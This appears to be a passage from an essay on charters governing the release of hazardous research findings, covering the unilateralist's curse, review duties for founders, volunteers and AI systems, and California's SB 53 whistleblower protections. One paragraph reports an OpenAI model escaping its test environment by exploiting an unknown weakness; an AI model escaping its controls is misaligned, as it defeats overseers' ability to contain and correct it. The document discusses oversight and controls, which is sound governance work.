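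The most practical objection is that no charter can bind outsiders. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of an important debate. A Canadian team later rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered by mail. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of one scientist in a hundred doing research that should have been left alone.

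A charter can still reduce risk when it doesn't bind outsiders, though they limit how much it can achieve. If five outsiders could each release a finding, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so wrongly, the risk of a wrongful release is about 23%. Adding ten insiders with the same freedom raises it to about 54%. An organisation can also make acceptance of its rules a condition of access. If outsiders are about to publish the same finding, reviewers should take that into account, since secrecy will then achieve less. This reason for release applies whoever wrote the paper.

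### The same duty to submit, with different powers

A middle position is to give everyone the same duty to submit work for review, but to limit who sees each finding and who decides whether to approve it. Every contributor would submit work that was or might be hazardous before it left the organisation, wait for an answer, and report accidental leaks, and nobody could approve their own work.

Bostrom and colleagues' slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" fits this arrangement. A researcher would have to accept a decision not to publish but could still believe it was wrong and say so to colleagues with access.

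Founders would submit their talks, posts and investor presentations for review like everyone else. It is hard, though, to find a reviewer whom the founder can't dismiss. An employee who depends on the founder for a job will tend to make the same judgements as the founder, so the second approval gives much less protection. A board member or an outside expert would be a better choice. Founders could still decide which projects to fund and whom to hire. They could probably also rewrite the charter, so it should require them to tell staff before a change takes effect.

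Volunteers could have the same duty without a say over other people's findings. Apart Research's plan to check every submission to its biosecurity event came close to this. The duty works less well on a server like EleutherAI's, where posting a half-formed idea already publishes it. An open community could set up a private channel for ideas that might be dangerous, and review models and datasets before release. Volunteers have a particularly good claim to a quick answer because nobody pays them to wait. They can also leave at any time with what they know, so a charter will always bind them less firmly than it binds employees.

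Teams with special clearance are harder to review. If small groups handled cryptographic weaknesses in close contact with the NSA, as the agency reportedly wanted, most of the company's usual reviewers could not see the work. The teams would still need a reviewer who had the same access but was not working on the project, because otherwise they would judge their own findings and be likely to share the same mistakes. That reviewer should also be independent of anyone who gains from secrecy, which is difficult if an intelligence agency decides who gets clearance. The company could at least publish how many findings it had withheld and when it would next review them, unless even the number would reveal something sensitive.

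AI systems can't meaningfully sign an agreement, and the threat of dismissal won't deter them. A written instruction may not be enough either. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that, in the incident behind the July attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment by exploiting an unknown weakness. The people who run the system must therefore be responsible for submitting work, and technical controls must stop results from leaving until someone has approved them.

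Two recent papers propose rules of this kind for AI systems that do scientific research. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests requiring explicit, logged human permission before an AI system starts a physical experiment, takes an irreversible step or releases an agent that can modify itself. It recommends that research institutions and laboratories that run experiments remotely adopt this as a minimum. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for human permission only for high-risk experiments, but adds dual-use review by the institution, access tied to verified users and purposes, and limits on what a system can buy or synthesise by itself. Neither list explicitly requires permission to publish a finding, but a charter could add this by treating publication as an irreversible step.

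AI systems could also help with reviews, but copies of one model should not count as separate reviewers, because they have the same training and may miss the same danger. Copies don't always agree. In the HAWK work, one copy of Claude rejected an idea that another got to work. Still, ten approvals from one model are much weaker evidence than ten from independent experts. A company that wants a second opinion should get it from a person, or at least from a differently trained model.

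### When a researcher needs to warn the public

The duty to submit work for review doesn't help when the reviewers are hiding the danger. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that most people with access presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. They reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have favoured release. A researcher can't hold such a vote without revealing the secret, but she can take the information to a public official who represents some of those outsiders.

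*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that people who defied their peers have often done great good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who urged doctors to wash their hands. The essay also argues that employers, funders and friends already press people to conform, and that a general rule of conformity would add to that pressure. Bostrom and colleagues concede that defiance may have done more good than harm overall, but suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The essay's argument is more convincing for sharing warnings than for sharing dangerous methods, because a researcher can tell a regulator that a model gives usable instructions for a weapon without passing on the instructions.

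California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some of these warnings. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An older state law protects all employees who report legal violations.

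| Who makes the report | Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protection for reporting a legal violation |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Yes | Yes |
| Other employee | No | Yes |
| Contractor, outside evaluator or volunteer | No | No |

A covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The company can't use a contract or internal policy to prevent such a report, so a conduct charter can't forbid it. As with section 43J in Britain, other confidentiality terms can remain in force. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

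Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and show the reports every quarter to their directors and officers, except those accused in them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not stop a company from trying to identify who made a report.

SB 53 protects an employee's warning about danger only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,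 or by escaping control. LawAI notes that this excludes a cyberattack directed by a person, however large. A researcher who warned that her company was handling a cryptographic weakness carelessly might therefore have no protection, unless the company had also broken a law.

Researchers can find it hard to tell whether they qualify. LawAI thinks a broad reading of "covered employee" could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only part of a safety team. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that met the law's computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. An employee elsewhere might not know how much computing a model had used. The law also does not explicitly protect statements to the press or the public, even in an emergency.

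An earlier version of the bill would have protected contractors as well as employees, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards. The loss of protection for contractors matters because AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous abilities. LawAI doubts that the maximum fine of $10,000 for retaliation would deter a large company, although an employee can also sue for damages.

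SB 53 could give conduct charters more force, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow the safety framework that the act makes it publish. If a company included its review of hazardous research in that framework, any employee could probably report a breach with legal protection. The legal risk could also discourage companies from including anything they are not required to.

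The law may change. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger fell short of the catastrophic scale California requires. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far. It would cover independent contractors and former employees, but it was still pending in November after an attempt to speed it through the Senate in September (Legal 500, 2026, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry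 Insiders*).

A charter could go beyond what the law requires and let any contributor take a serious concern to a regulator, and to the public if the regulator did not act in time, as long as the warning left out details that would help someone cause harm. The unilateralist's curse applies to warnings too. If ten people each had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one would again be about 40%. False alarms can frighten people and draw attention to a hazard, which is a good reason to check most concerns privately first. But other people can usually correct a false alarm, unlike a dangerous method, which they can't recall once it is released.

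Researchers also face different personal risks when they give a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifetime ban on criticizing the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. An outside tester may have no equity to lose, but the company can stop hiring that tester, and SB 53 does not prevent this.
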